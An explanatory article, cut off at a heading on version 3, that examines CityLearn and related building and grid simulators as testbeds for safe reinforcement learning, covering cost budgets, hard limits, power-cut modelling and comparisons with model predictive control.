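# CityLearn and other energy simulators as tests of safe reinforcement learning for critical infrastructure

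## What are a safe reinforcement learning agent and an energy simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward, after each one. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping some other quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the load on a power line, within bounds. An energy simulator is a program that calculates how a building, a district or an electricity grid responds to a controller's decisions, so researchers can train and compare agents without using real equipment. One of the best known is CityLearn, which simulates districts of buildings. Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues presented it in *CityLearn* (2020).

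CityLearn began as a tool for research on demand response, which means changing when or how much electricity customers use to suit the grid, usually in response to a price or a signal. Buildings account for about 70% of electricity demand in the United States, and Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues cite an estimate that demand response could lower peak demand by roughly 7% to 27%, depending on the region. Batteries, hot-water tanks and a building's structure can all help shift demand by storing energy when electricity is cheap or the sun is shining and releasing it later. Reinforcement learning is one way to automate the choice of when to store and release energy each hour under uncertain weather.

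### One house, hour by hour

A house might have solar panels, a battery and a heat pump for heating and cooling. The heat pump moves heat between indoors and outdoors instead of producing it, so in winter it delivers more heat than it uses in electricity. Each unit of electricity delivers less heat as the outdoor air gets colder. The formula and typical values in Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues give about 1.6 units of heat per unit of electricity for a target of 50 °C when it is freezing outside, and about 2.0 units when it is 10 °C. Delivering the same heat therefore takes less electricity on a mild afternoon than on a colder night, which saves money even at a flat price.

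The battery's state of charge is how full it is, as a share of its capacity. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated power-system tasks, updates this number at each step by adding the energy in, less charging losses, or subtracting the energy out, plus discharging losses. It then keeps the result within the battery's upper and lower limits. A 10 kWh battery at 40% that charges at 2 kW for an hour with 95% efficiency gains 1.9 kWh and ends at 59%. At 95% full, the same request adds only the 0.5 kWh that still fits, so the action the equipment applies can differ from the one the agent requests.

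At three in the afternoon the agent receives an observation: the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the panels' output, the battery's state of charge, the electricity price and the hour. It returns an action, here two numbers, one for the battery and one for the heat pump. The house responds over the next hour, and at four o'clock the agent receives a new observation and a reward, perhaps the negative of the hour's electricity bill. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes the same exchange for the second version of the simulator. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which may be a simulated day, month or year.

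Many simulators from different laboratories run this loop through a common interface, Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024). It is the maintained successor of OpenAI Gym, which the first CityLearn used. A "reset" function starts an episode, and a "step" function applies an action, moves the simulation forward and returns the next observation and the reward. An observation space defines the form of the observations, and an action space defines which actions are valid. A learning algorithm that fits this interface can run on a toy problem and on a district of buildings with little change to its code.

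Gymnasium also distinguishes termination, when the task itself is over and no further reward can follow, from truncation, when time runs out on a process that would otherwise continue. If a simulated month of battery control ends in termination, energy left in the battery has no value, so training favours policies that drain it by the last hour. If the month ends in truncation, the algorithm estimates the future reward available from the final state. As Towers and colleagues describe it, the step function returns a reward but no separate safety cost, so builders of safe-learning testbeds have to add one.

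### From a reward to a limit

A Markov decision process describes the loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A real controller rarely observes the full state. For instance, a thermometer in the hall doesn't measure the heat in the walls. The usual model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an observation reveals only part of the state.

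A policy, written π, has an expected return:

J_R(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the possible outcomes of the weather and other chance events. Later rewards count for less. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a saving 24 hours from now counts for about 79% of the same saving now. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest J_R.

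A reward does not by itself set a limit on what the agent may do. A designer can subtract a penalty for discomfort from the reward, but the agent then trades comfort against energy at a rate set by the weights. Nweye and colleagues trained an agent to run a heat pump for cooling, using a comfort reward with an extra penalty for over-cooling. The larger penalty weights cut electricity consumption by up to 12% but raised discomfort by almost 100%.

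The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the limit out of the reward. It adds a cost function C, which returns a safety cost at each step, and a cost budget c. In the notation of McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c.

J_R(π) is the expected return, as before. J_C(π) is the same kind of average with safety costs in place of rewards, and c is the limit the experimenter sets on it. In the house, R might be the negative of the electricity drawn from the grid, C the number of degrees by which the room misses its set temperature, and c the maximum total of those degrees for the month. A policy that exceeds c is not a solution, even if it saves a lot of money. A CMDP can contain several costs, each with its own limit. Pan and colleagues make every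 task return the reward and the costs as separate outputs, so that violations are not hidden in the overall score.

### Four meanings of "safe"

The condition J_C(π) ≤ c is only one way to define a safe policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For buildings and grids, the most important distinctions are between safety on average, in the worst cases, at every step, and during learning.

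The CMDP condition above, which is among the most popular in research, requires safety only on average. The mean over many episodes must stay within the budget, but any single episode can exceed it.

Such a mean can stay within budget even when rare episodes are disastrous. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the short path to the goal usually incurs a cost of 2 but incurs 20 when a guard is present. With a 15% chance of a guard, the average is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, just inside a budget of 5. In the worst 5% of episodes the cost is 20, four times the budget. The long path always costs 4, so it meets the budget on both measures, though it earns less reward. An experimenter who wants the agent to take the long path has to apply the budget to the bad outcomes, usually through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst given fraction of episodes.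 A stricter variant in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires every episode to stay within budget with probability one.

Even a worst-case budget adds up costs over time, so many good hours can offset a few terrible ones. In an experiment with CityLearn, McCarthy and colleagues allowed one degree of deviation from the desired temperature at each of the 720 hourly steps of a month, which gives a budget of 720. A hypothetical policy might keep a room half a degree off target for 710 hours but leave it 12 degrees too cold during a ten-hour power cut, at 8 °C instead of 20 °C, for example. If the cost counts degrees, the total is 710 × 0.5 + 10 × 12 = 475, about a third below the budget. If every month looks like this one, the policy stays within the budget both on average and in its worst months.

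A hard limit, which must hold at every time step, rules this policy out. A policy that never strays by more than one degree cannot exceed 720 over the month, but a policy can total less than 720 and still stray by more than one degree in some hours. Pan and colleagues apply hard limits to overloaded lines and missing reserve capacity in their transmission-grid task, where a policy fails if it violates either limit at a single step. One common way to enforce a hard limit is a safety filter, which checks each action and corrects it before it reaches the equipment.

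A budget can approximate a hard limit if the cost counts violations and the budget is very small. The chance of at least one violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.05 violations per episode caps that chance at 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, derives a guarantee from this kind of cost and notes that limiting the expected count is not equivalent to limiting the chance of a violation. A policy that breaks the limit for ten steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected count of 0.1 per episode. It meets the 5% cap but exceeds the budget, so the approximation is cautious.

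The conditions so far apply to a finished policy, but an agent learns by trying things, and many of its early attempts are bad. Safety during training requires every policy the agent tries to meet the chosen condition. Many CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their own method keeps each trial policy within an average budget with high probability. It needs a rough model of the system, a bound on that model's error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within the bound. A simulator can provide the rough model. McCarthy and colleagues, by contrast, don't guarantee safety during training and aim for policies that are safe once in use.

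Researchers choose what to test partly by how easy it is to test. According to Wachi and colleagues, the algorithms in widely used open-source packages mostly implement budgets that apply on average or to every episode, rather than limits at each step. Stricter conditions also usually lower the reward a policy can reach.

### Other controllers, and two learning algorithms

A learning agent has to compete with simpler and older methods. Rule-based control, the usual practice in buildings, follows fixed if-then rules and schedules, such as charging the battery from 10:00 to 16:00 and discharging it from 17:00 to 21:00. Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model and forecasts to optimise a plan for the coming hours, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new situation. MPC can include temperature or power limits directly in the optimisation. It needs a good model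 and, as Vignola and colleagues observe, enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A trained agent has done most of its computing beforehand and only has to evaluate its policy during operation.

All of these controllers can run in CityLearn, and the learned ones do not always perform best. In examples that Nweye and colleagues report, reinforcement learning lowered one building's energy costs by up to 6.7% more than rule-based control, but finely tuned rules had a 2.6% advantage in cutting the average daily peak of two buildings.

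Two general-purpose learning algorithms recur throughout this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers new data with the current policy before each round of updates. To keep changes to the policy small, PPO's objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and so needs less new data. SAC also rewards randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration. Neither algorithm includes a safety limit in its basic form. Safe variants add one, often by a Lagrangian method, which penalises unsafe behaviour with an adjustable weight.

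### What a simulator replaces and what it leaves open

A simulator replaces everything outside the agent with software. Equations or learned models represent the physical system, data files supply the weather, and schedules or statistical models represent the occupants. In Nweye and colleagues' version of CityLearn, a neural network predicts the indoor temperature from recent temperatures, sunshine, occupancy and the heating or cooling supplied, and another model gives the probability that an occupant overrides the thermostat. In a grid simulator, the physical system is the network, and the core of the program is the power flow calculation, which works out voltages and line loadings from what each point of the grid generates and consumes. The main advantage of simulation is that an agent can gain years of experience in much less time. McCarthy and colleagues trained their CityLearn agents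 for 3 million steps, or about 340 years of hourly operation for one house.

The user of a simulator decides what counts as good or safe behaviour. CityLearn lets users supply their own reward function, and Pan and colleagues leave both rewards and safety costs to the user. For their CityLearn experiment, McCarthy and colleagues chose a reward for reducing the building's demand on the grid, a cost for missing the desired temperature, a budget of 720 and a chance of about 10% that the power is out at any given step. Each of these choices affects how an agent is judged. For example, the invented policy with its monthly total of 475 is safe under their budget but would be unsafe under a budget of half a degree per hour, or 360 for the month.

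## Why test safe learning agents on buildings and power grids?

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes. In an occupied building, those mistakes leave people too cold or too hot, and on a live grid they can leave people without power. *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies* (Blum, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in real buildings as "risky, expensive, and time-consuming". Owners have to keep the heating and ventilation running during a test. The weather also never repeats exactly, so two controllers rarely face the same conditions, whereas a simulator can test both with the same January weather.

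A simulator also saves time. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run the heat pump of a simulated house in Brussels. Each agent completed about 34 simulated years of practice in 10 to 13 minutes.

These reasons apply equally to simulating a robot or a car. The case for buildings and grids in particular depends on what their limits measure and what can go wrong in them.

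### A touched obstacle and an overheated room

The standard tests of constrained learning come from robotics. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on OpenAI's Safety Gym to provide a suite of tasks in which a simple robot, such as a small car or a four-legged walker, must travel to a goal, push a box or press buttons while avoiding pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and hazard zones. In the two tasks that McCarthy and colleagues used, the robot incurs a safety cost of 1 for colliding with an obstacle, entering a forbidden zone or pressing the wrong button. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a common limit, a total safety cost of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If each bad step adds 1 to the total, the robot may break the rules on up to 2.5% of steps.

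A cost of 1 records that the robot broke a rule, but doesn't measure damage. *AutoCost* (2023) describes the hazard zones as dangerous "but non-physical" areas, and according to *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), touching a hazard or a pillar doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The scale of the cost also depends on the task, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out, so a budget of 25 can be stricter in one task than in another. These limitations make it hard to say whether a given budget is safe enough for anything outside the suite, though they matter little for ranking algorithms, which is the suite's purpose.

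Safety failures in buildings and power grids can be measured in physical units, such as the temperature of an overheated room or the unserved load, which is the electricity customers needed but didn't get. Liebeskind and colleagues measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the permitted range multiplied by the number of hours. Among their controllers that used a model of the house, the best on this measure accumulated 4.3 kelvin-hours in two weeks, equivalent to half a degree outside the range for less than nine hours. A building manager can judge whether that is acceptable.

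Even with physical units, researchers must choose what to count. A total in kelvin-hours can hide a short, severe cold spell among many mild hours. Counting only the time outside the range is worse, because it ignores the size of the deviations. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, found that measure unreliable, since a controller that stays slightly outside the range for longer is often preferable to one with brief but large deviations.

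Another difference is that an agent running a building or a grid has to do its job in order to be safe, which makes it harder to pass the test by doing very little. In navigation tasks, a robot that barely moves rarely hits anything. Ji and colleagues report results for PPO with a Lagrangian method on 20 such tasks. It stayed within the budget on 14 of them, but on six of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of the reward that ordinary PPO earned. A building in winter gets too cold if the agent does nothing. When Liebeskind and colleagues gave comfort a very low weight, their controllers left the heat pump off and accumulated about 2,390 kelvin-hours in two weeks, an average of 7 degrees outside the comfort range. A grid also needs constant control, because supply has to equal demand all the time.

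### Power cuts and competing limits

A robot can usually steer around a hazard, but a household agent can't prevent a power cut and can only reduce its effects. McCarthy and colleagues chose CityLearn partly for this reason. To prepare for an outage, the agent has to keep energy in the battery, which may mean giving up savings on all the days when the power stays on.

Their results show that such a test is useful, but also that an agent can stay within a cost budget and still perform badly during outages. Two agents trained to limit the worst 5% of months kept the average cost of those months at about 700 and 703, within the budget of 720. Yet the indoor temperature was outside its permitted band for about 70% and 65% of outage time. An agent trained only to limit the average cost did slightly worse, at 73%. McCarthy and colleagues could see this problem because they measured outage hours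 separately. Their outages were also fairly common, at about 72 hours in a 30-day month, so the agents had plenty of practice. An agent would have much less to learn from if power cuts came only once in several years.

Energy systems also impose several limits at once. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in an energy community, a group of households and businesses that share locally generated electricity. An electric car has to reach a certain charge before it leaves, a washing machine has to finish by a deadline, and in the evening the grid operator asks everyone to draw less power for an hour. Meanwhile, a meter stops sending data and a battery fails to respond to a command. A controller could lower the community's bill by failing to charge the car, and someone looking only at the total cost would not notice.

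Many of these devices have different owners and receive different information. In one task from Pan and colleagues, twelve agents control batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on the same network, and each agent observes only part of it. Safety-Gymnasium also has multi-agent tasks, but in its robot-running tasks the agents control different parts of one robot's body.

The argument from industrial need is weaker. In *SafeOR-Gym*, a suite of industrial planning tasks, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) complain that most safe-learning benchmarks concentrate on robotics and rarely cover energy systems, manufacturing or supply chains. One of them works at ExxonMobil, and McCarthy and two of his co-authors work at IBM. These affiliations show that companies are interested, but not that building owners or grid operators are asking for learned controllers. In a later overview of BOPTEST,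 Blum, Lu and colleagues report that new control methods of all kinds spread slowly, which they blame on a lack of benchmarks, the risk of operating real systems and the difficulty of building realistic models. Better simulators would help with all three problems, whether or not the controllers are learned.

### Four building simulators

CityLearn has the simplest physics and the broadest scope of the main building simulators. The first version read each building's heating and cooling demand from files that a separate physics program had produced in advance. This let Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues simulate whole districts quickly. Both this version and the second, which uses a neural network, leave out most of the detail inside a building, such as air ducts, valves and individual rooms.

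Sinergym connects learning agents to EnergyPlus, a widely used program that calculates how heat moves through a building's walls, windows and equipment. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues supply 87 ready-made environments and can add random variation to the outdoor temperature, so an agent doesn't simply learn one year's weather. The default reward at each step is

r = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_T D

P is the power the building uses and D is the discomfort, which is zero while the temperature is within the comfort range. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of energy relative to comfort, and λ_P and λ_T scale the two terms to similar sizes. Sinergym also reports the two terms separately, so a researcher can remove D from the reward and treat it as a safety cost.

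Blum and colleagues point out that EnergyPlus doesn't model how pressure drives air and water through ducts and pipes, and that it can't take time steps shorter than a minute. It therefore can't fully represent the small, fast control loops that move valves and dampers in a real building.

BOPTEST uses Modelica, a language for describing physical systems by equations, to build detailed emulators of particular buildings, including the controls already installed in them. A test case fixes the building, weather, occupants, energy prices and a baseline controller. An outside controller can take over some of the signals and leave the rest to the baseline. BOPTEST itself calculates indicators such as energy use and discomfort and returns them through a separate request, so researchers don't each score results differently. This detail makes BOPTEST less flexible and more demanding to run. Liebeskind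 and colleagues trained their agents on 128 parallel copies of a rewritten version of one test case and used the original only to evaluate them. The two versions agreed to within 0.054 degrees and 0.13% of energy use.

BEAR, which Zhang, Shi and Chen (2022), in *BEAR*, introduced, sits between these extremes. It treats a building as a set of zones that store heat and exchange it through walls, much as a circuit stores charge and passes it through resistors. The temperature T of zone i changes according to

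C_i dT_i/dt = Σ_j (T_j − T_i)/R_ij + Q_i

C_i is the heat the zone absorbs per degree of warming, R_ij is the resistance to heat flow between the zone and each neighbour j, and Q_i is the heat from equipment, people and sunshine. Suppose a room stores 2 kWh per degree and has a resistance of 5 degrees per kilowatt to the outdoors. At 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, it loses heat at 20/5 = 4 kW. If the heating fails, the room starts to cool at 4/2 = 2 degrees an hour.

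A user who doesn't know the values of C and R can fit a model to recorded temperatures and power use from a particular building. BEAR gains this flexibility by simplifying the shapes of rooms, the shadows on windows, the opening of doors and how the equipment delivers heat.

| Simulator | Source of the physics | What the user gains | What the user gives up | Safety cost apart from the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
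| CityLearn | Precalculated demand or a neural network | Many buildings, high speed | Detail inside each building | No; version 3 adds separate indicators for missed services and broken limits |
| Sinergym | EnergyPlus | Established physics, varied weather | Fast control loops, pressure and flow | Not by default, but it reports the discomfort term separately |
| BOPTEST | Modelica emulators | Realistic equipment and controls, common scoring | Freedom to change the test case, light computing | Not as a cost at each step; discomfort is available on request |
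| BEAR | Heat-flow equations or a model fitted to data | Easy adjustment to a given building | Realistic equipment and room shapes | No; the default reward combines energy and temperature error |

### Were these simulators built for safety?

The last column of the table supports the main objection to using these simulators as safety tests, which is that their builders mostly wanted to compare energy savings. In the first CityLearn, the agent could not even affect comfort, because a backup controller overrode any action that would have left a building short of heat. Pan and colleagues complain that power-system simulators in general often lack a standard way of counting violations. Building researchers usually mix comfort into the reward. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures whose weights the researchers had chosen by trial.

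As in CityLearn, the results depend heavily on the reward weights. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO in a simulated office with two settings of the weight on temperature. The rooms were on average 1.0 degree from the target with the higher weight and 2.6 degrees with the lower. In Sinergym's data centre example, the learned controllers cut energy use by 15% to 18% in several months, partly by letting temperatures drift closer to the edge of the permitted range. That's a sensible way to save energy, but it leaves less margin for a heatwave or a faulty sensor.

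A researcher can get around the objection by calculating a safety cost from the temperatures and loads that the simulator already returns, as McCarthy and colleagues and Liebeskind and colleagues both did. But each group then chooses its own limit, so their results can't be compared. Newer suites, such as those from Pan and colleagues and from Ramanujam and colleagues, return separate costs.

The choice of baseline can also distort a comparison. Blum and colleagues cite a study in which good control practice saved up to 67% of energy compared with poor practice, but only 12% compared with average practice in the same climate. Safety results have the same problem. In the experiment by Liebeskind and colleagues, the baseline was the test case's own controller, which accumulated 59 kelvin-hours of discomfort in two weeks, far more than the best alternatives. About half of that came in the two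 hours after the comfort range changed, because the baseline had no forecast of the change and couldn't heat the house in advance. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from better information.

### Is a cold room a safety problem?

A cold room is usually a much smaller harm than a blackout. A house also cools slowly, so a controller often has hours to correct a mistake, and a few kelvin-hours of discomfort over two weeks may not bother anyone. Grid failures can disrupt economic activity and public services, as Pan and colleagues note. An algorithm that keeps a house comfortable on average may still fail to keep a power line below its limit at every step.

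A controller's mistakes in a building usually do little harm, so researchers can take a controller from the simulator to a real house and check whether the simulated result holds. The same test would be far more dangerous on a live transmission grid. Buildings are therefore a good place to study how well safe learning carries over to real equipment, but success there is only weak evidence about grids.

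### Do the older methods already work?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a more practical challenge, because it is hard to beat when it has a good model. Zhang and colleagues gave MPC the exact equations of their simulated office. With the higher weight on temperature, it held the rooms almost perfectly at the target. The learning agents SAC and PPO were off by 0.8 and 1.0 degrees and used about as much energy as MPC. The rule-based controller was off by 2.5 degrees and used more than twice as much energy, but it was a crude one that heated below the target and cooled above it.

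The exact equations of a real building aren't available, so Liebeskind and colleagues made the comparison harder for model predictive control by giving it a simplified model fitted to two weeks of data from the simulated house. They then compared treating comfort as one term in a weighted sum with treating it as a limit to hold whenever possible. The limit could still be violated, because the house sometimes started outside the permitted temperature range and had no cooling.

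With comfort as a limit, MPC used 2.30 kWh per square metre over two weeks and had 4.3 kelvin-hours of comfort violations. SAC with the same limit used 2.81 kWh per square metre, about 22% more, and had 7.5 kelvin-hours of violations. With comfort as a weighted term, MPC, SAC and another learning algorithm differed by at most 2% in energy use at the largest weight all three shared, although the learned controllers had about twice as many violations as MPC. Changing from the weighted term to the limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by about 30% for the learned controllers. The choice between a limit and a weighted term thus affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

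MPC had an advantage in this comparison because it received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat that people and appliances would give off. The agents received forecasts for only a few points in the next 12 hours and none for that indoor heat. Liebeskind and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. MPC won several, but reinforcement learning beat a linear form of MPC in one study of systems that combined several kinds of energy, with realistic forecast errors.

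The usual argument for learning is strongest for agents that learn from a building's own data, or that can apply what they learned in one building to another. The argument is that the model for MPC takes either expert time or suitable data to build, as *Counter-Dyna* (2026) points out, which is a real burden when every building is different. But an agent that trains in a simulator needs a model too, and often a more detailed one. The two-week model in the Brussels house took only about 16 seconds to fit, and it predicted later temperatures with a typical error of 0.25 degrees.

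Speed is a weaker reason to use learning agents in buildings. The trained agents took about 22 millionths of a second to choose an action and MPC took about 4 seconds, but both are fast enough for a controller that acts every 15 minutes. Speed matters more where decisions must be made quickly or the system is too large to optimise in time.

Buildings have strong alternatives to reinforcement learning, which weakens the claim that they need it but makes them a better test of it. Safety-Gymnasium's published results compare learning algorithms with one another, so they show which algorithm does best but not how much it could still improve. In a building simulator, a learning agent can also be compared with model predictive control that has an exact model and perfect forecasts, which is a demanding standard, and with a well-tuned set of rules, which shows what an owner could have without learning.

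## Which limits does CityLearn place on a controller?

CityLearn began in 2019 at the University of Texas at Austin and has had three main versions. A controller could not make anyone uncomfortable until the second version. The third added deadlines, equipment faults and limits on electric power.

A simulator can enforce a limit by changing the agent's action, in which case every agent satisfies it. It can also let the agent break the limit and report how often that happened, or leave the limit entirely to the reward function that the user writes. An agent's safety record in CityLearn means something different in each case.

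### What the public contests scored

CityLearn's developers ran a yearly contest, the CityLearn Challenge, from 2020 to 2023. In the 2020 edition, as Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues describe it, agents controlled the hot-water and chilled-water tanks of four simulated districts, each with nine buildings and its own climate. The organisers scored each district's electricity use on five measures, including its highest peak and how sharply demand rose from one hour to the next. They divided each score by that of a rule-based controller, so a result below 1 meant the agent had done better than that controller. The winner averaged 0.879, and two of the four teams in the final ranking scored above 1.

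The 2021 edition of the CityLearn Challenge trained and scored agents on the same four-year run, so their early mistakes counted toward their scores. The 2022 edition used data from 17 homes in Fontana, California, and scored battery control on cost and emissions. *The Quest to Use AI to Make Buildings More Efficient* (Levy, 2023) reports that more than 600 people from 50 countries took part.

Comfort entered the scoring in 2023, when agents also controlled heat pumps. *Important Updates for Phase II of CityLearn Challenge 2023*, published by AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, lists four weighted scores: comfort, emissions, effect on the grid, and resilience during power cuts. A team could therefore let a house get warmer to flatten the load if the weights made that worthwhile. None of the four editions set a safety budget that an agent had to stay within.

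### Version 1: a guarantee of comfort

In version 1 of CityLearn, the agent can't change a building's hourly heating, cooling and hot water needs, which come from a file. It decides only when to charge and discharge the storage tanks and batteries, and a backup controller corrects any request that would leave those needs unmet.

The correction is a single line of arithmetic. The published equation adds kilowatt-hours to a state of charge, which is a fraction, so it needs restating. In kilowatt-hours throughout, and leaving out heat losses, it becomes

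E_{t+1} = E_t + max{ min{ a_t C, Q_max − Q_dem }, −Q_dem }

E_t is the energy in the tank at hour t and C is the tank's capacity. The agent's action a_t is the requested change in stored energy as a share of C, positive to add energy and negative to release it. Q_max is the most heat the heat pump can deliver in the hour, and Q_dem is the heat the building needs.

For example, a building might need 15 kWh in an hour and have a 60 kWh tank and a heat pump that can deliver 20 kWh in that hour. If the agent chooses an action of 0.25, which means storing 15 kWh, the heat pump supplies the building first and has only 5 kWh left for the tank. If the agent instead chooses to release 20 kWh from the tank, the backup controller cuts the release to 15 kWh because the building can use no more.

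These two cuts keep the heat pump within its own range. Its output is whatever the building needs plus whatever goes into the tank, or minus whatever comes out:

Q_hp = Q_dem + (E_{t+1} − E_t)

In the example, the heat pump delivers 15 + 5 = 20 kWh, its maximum, when the agent asks to store energy, and 15 − 15 = 0 kWh when the agent asks to release it. Storing or releasing more would require an output above 20 kWh or below zero.

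The guarantee also depends on the size of the equipment. Before a run starts, CityLearn looks up the building's highest hourly demand and makes the heat pump or heater large enough to meet it, so the building never needs more heat in an hour than the equipment can supply. In a real house, however, the heat pump may be too small for an unusually cold night.

Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues present this design as an advantage, because researchers can work on the shape of electricity demand without risking anyone's comfort. But since an agent cannot violate comfort, researchers cannot test whether it would have protected it. Suppose the safety cost is the number of degrees between the indoor temperature and its target. The indoor temperature comes from the file, so the total cost is the same for an agent that manages the tank well and for one that tries to empty it every hour. In the notation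 of constrained Markov decision processes, J_C(π) has the same value for every policy π, so a cost budget accepts either all policies or none.

The only other limits in version 1 are on the storage equipment. A battery has a capacity, a maximum power and a charging rate that can fall as it fills. In one example setting, charging slows to a fifth of full power when the battery is nearly full. Unlike the tanks, the battery isn't restricted by the building's demand. If it releases more electricity than the building is using, the surplus goes to the neighbours or the grid. No rule caps how much the whole district may draw from the grid or send back, though a high peak lowers an agent's score.

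### Version 2: a temperature that can go wrong

Version 2 lets the agent set the heat pump's power, which gives it a way to cause harm. If the agent runs a 5 kW heat pump at 0.4 of its maximum power for an hour, the pump uses 2 kWh. When it is freezing outdoors, that produces about 3.2 kWh of heat, assuming an efficiency typical of version 1's formula. A house that needs 5 kWh to stay at its target temperature will cool down. In version 1, the house would have received the full 5 kWh whatever the agent did.

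In version 2, the neural network that predicts indoor temperature is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type designed for sequential data. Its inputs cover a window of recent hours, in practice 12. The training data come from EnergyPlus simulations. Nweye and colleagues first calculate the heating or cooling needed to hold the target temperature. They then rerun the simulation with random amounts between 0.3 and 1.7 times that figure, and once with no heating or cooling. The network therefore also learns from rooms that are too cold or too hot, conditions that an agent will often produce during training.

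CityLearn doesn't stop the temperature from leaving the comfort band. After a run, it reports the share of time steps outside the band, with separate figures for cold and heat, as well as the average and largest deviations.

During training, the agent learns about comfort only through the reward. To save energy, the comfort reward in version 2 penalizes temperatures above and below the target differently. In winter, with a target of 20 °C and a band of 2 degrees either side, the agent receives no penalty for a room at 19 °C but loses 1 point for a room at 21 °C, because the extra degree wastes heat. Outside the band, the penalty is the deviation from the target raised to a power that the user chooses. If that power is 2, the agent loses 9 points for a room at 17 °C.

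LF Energy still describes CityLearn's backup controller as guaranteeing that comfort is "always met, regardless of agent decisions". That is true of version 1. In version 2, it is true only for needs that the agent doesn't control directly, such as hot water, and only while the power is on. A researcher who relies on the description could assume that comfort is guaranteed when it depends on the agent's decisions.

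### Occupants who turn up the thermostat

People don't all want the same temperature, and version 2 can simulate occupants who override the thermostat. The probability of an override in a given hour depends on the indoor temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(a + bT)})

The numbers a and b come from records of real thermostats. With made-up values of a = 15 and b = −1, an occupant would turn up the heating with a probability of about 5% at 18 °C and 27% at 16 °C.

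Nweye and colleagues describe a test of this model with ten simulated homes in Montreal over three winter months. During periods of high demand lasting three or four hours, the controller lowered the thermostats by 1.1 °C, and the occupants could raise them again. The homes used about 17% less electricity in those periods, even though some occupants raised the thermostats. Over ten rounds of training, the agents also learned to cause fewer overrides.

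An override is a more direct sign of discomfort than a temperature outside a fixed band, but the model covers only people whose behaviour follows the temperature. In an earlier study, seven of 20 occupants showed no link between turning up the heating and any measured indoor or outdoor condition. The method excludes such households before fitting the formula. The simulated occupants are therefore more predictable than real ones, and an agent can learn to satisfy them more easily.

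### Power cuts from reliability statistics

Electricity companies publish two averages that version 2 uses to generate power cuts. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions an average customer has in a year, not counting momentary ones. The Customer Average Interruption Duration Index (CAIDI) is the average time it takes to restore the power. Each simulated day has a power cut with probability

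p = SAIFI / 365

The starting hour is equally likely to be any hour of the day. The length follows an exponential distribution, in which short cuts are common and long ones rare, with CAIDI as the average. (The published formula makes CAIDI the rate of the distribution instead of its average, which would give shorter power cuts to places where repairs take longer.)

Suppose customers have 1.5 power cuts a year, lasting two hours on average. The probability of a power cut on any given day is then 0.4%, and 88% of 30-day months have none. The agents that McCarthy and colleagues trained in CityLearn went through roughly 300,000 hours without power. With these statistics, the same training would contain only about 1,000. It would include around nine power cuts longer than eight hours, when a battery runs flat and a house gets seriously cold. A researcher who uses realistic statistics has to train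 for much longer or accept that the agent has had very little training on the worst cases.

The model also gives every day of the year the same chance of a power cut. Nweye and colleagues mention heat waves, winter storms and wildfires as causes of power cuts, so real ones are more likely when a house most needs heating or cooling. An agent that does well against randomly timed cuts may be unprepared for one during a cold spell. Users can instead supply their own list of power cuts, for example one based on a historical storm.

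During a power cut, the building has only its solar panels and stored energy, and the simulator stops an agent from drawing more power than these can supply. It then reports how much of the needed energy the building did not get, and the share of the power cut during which the rooms were outside the comfort band. The 2023 contest averaged these two figures to get its resilience score.

At all other times a building can draw any amount of power. Nweye and colleagues state that version 2 has no model of the grid. If 100 homes each start charging a battery at 5 kW at midnight because electricity has just become cheaper, the district draws an extra 500 kW. On a real street the extra load might overheat a transformer. Version 2 reports a higher peak but does not simulate the overheating.

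### Version 3: a car charger and a crowded phase

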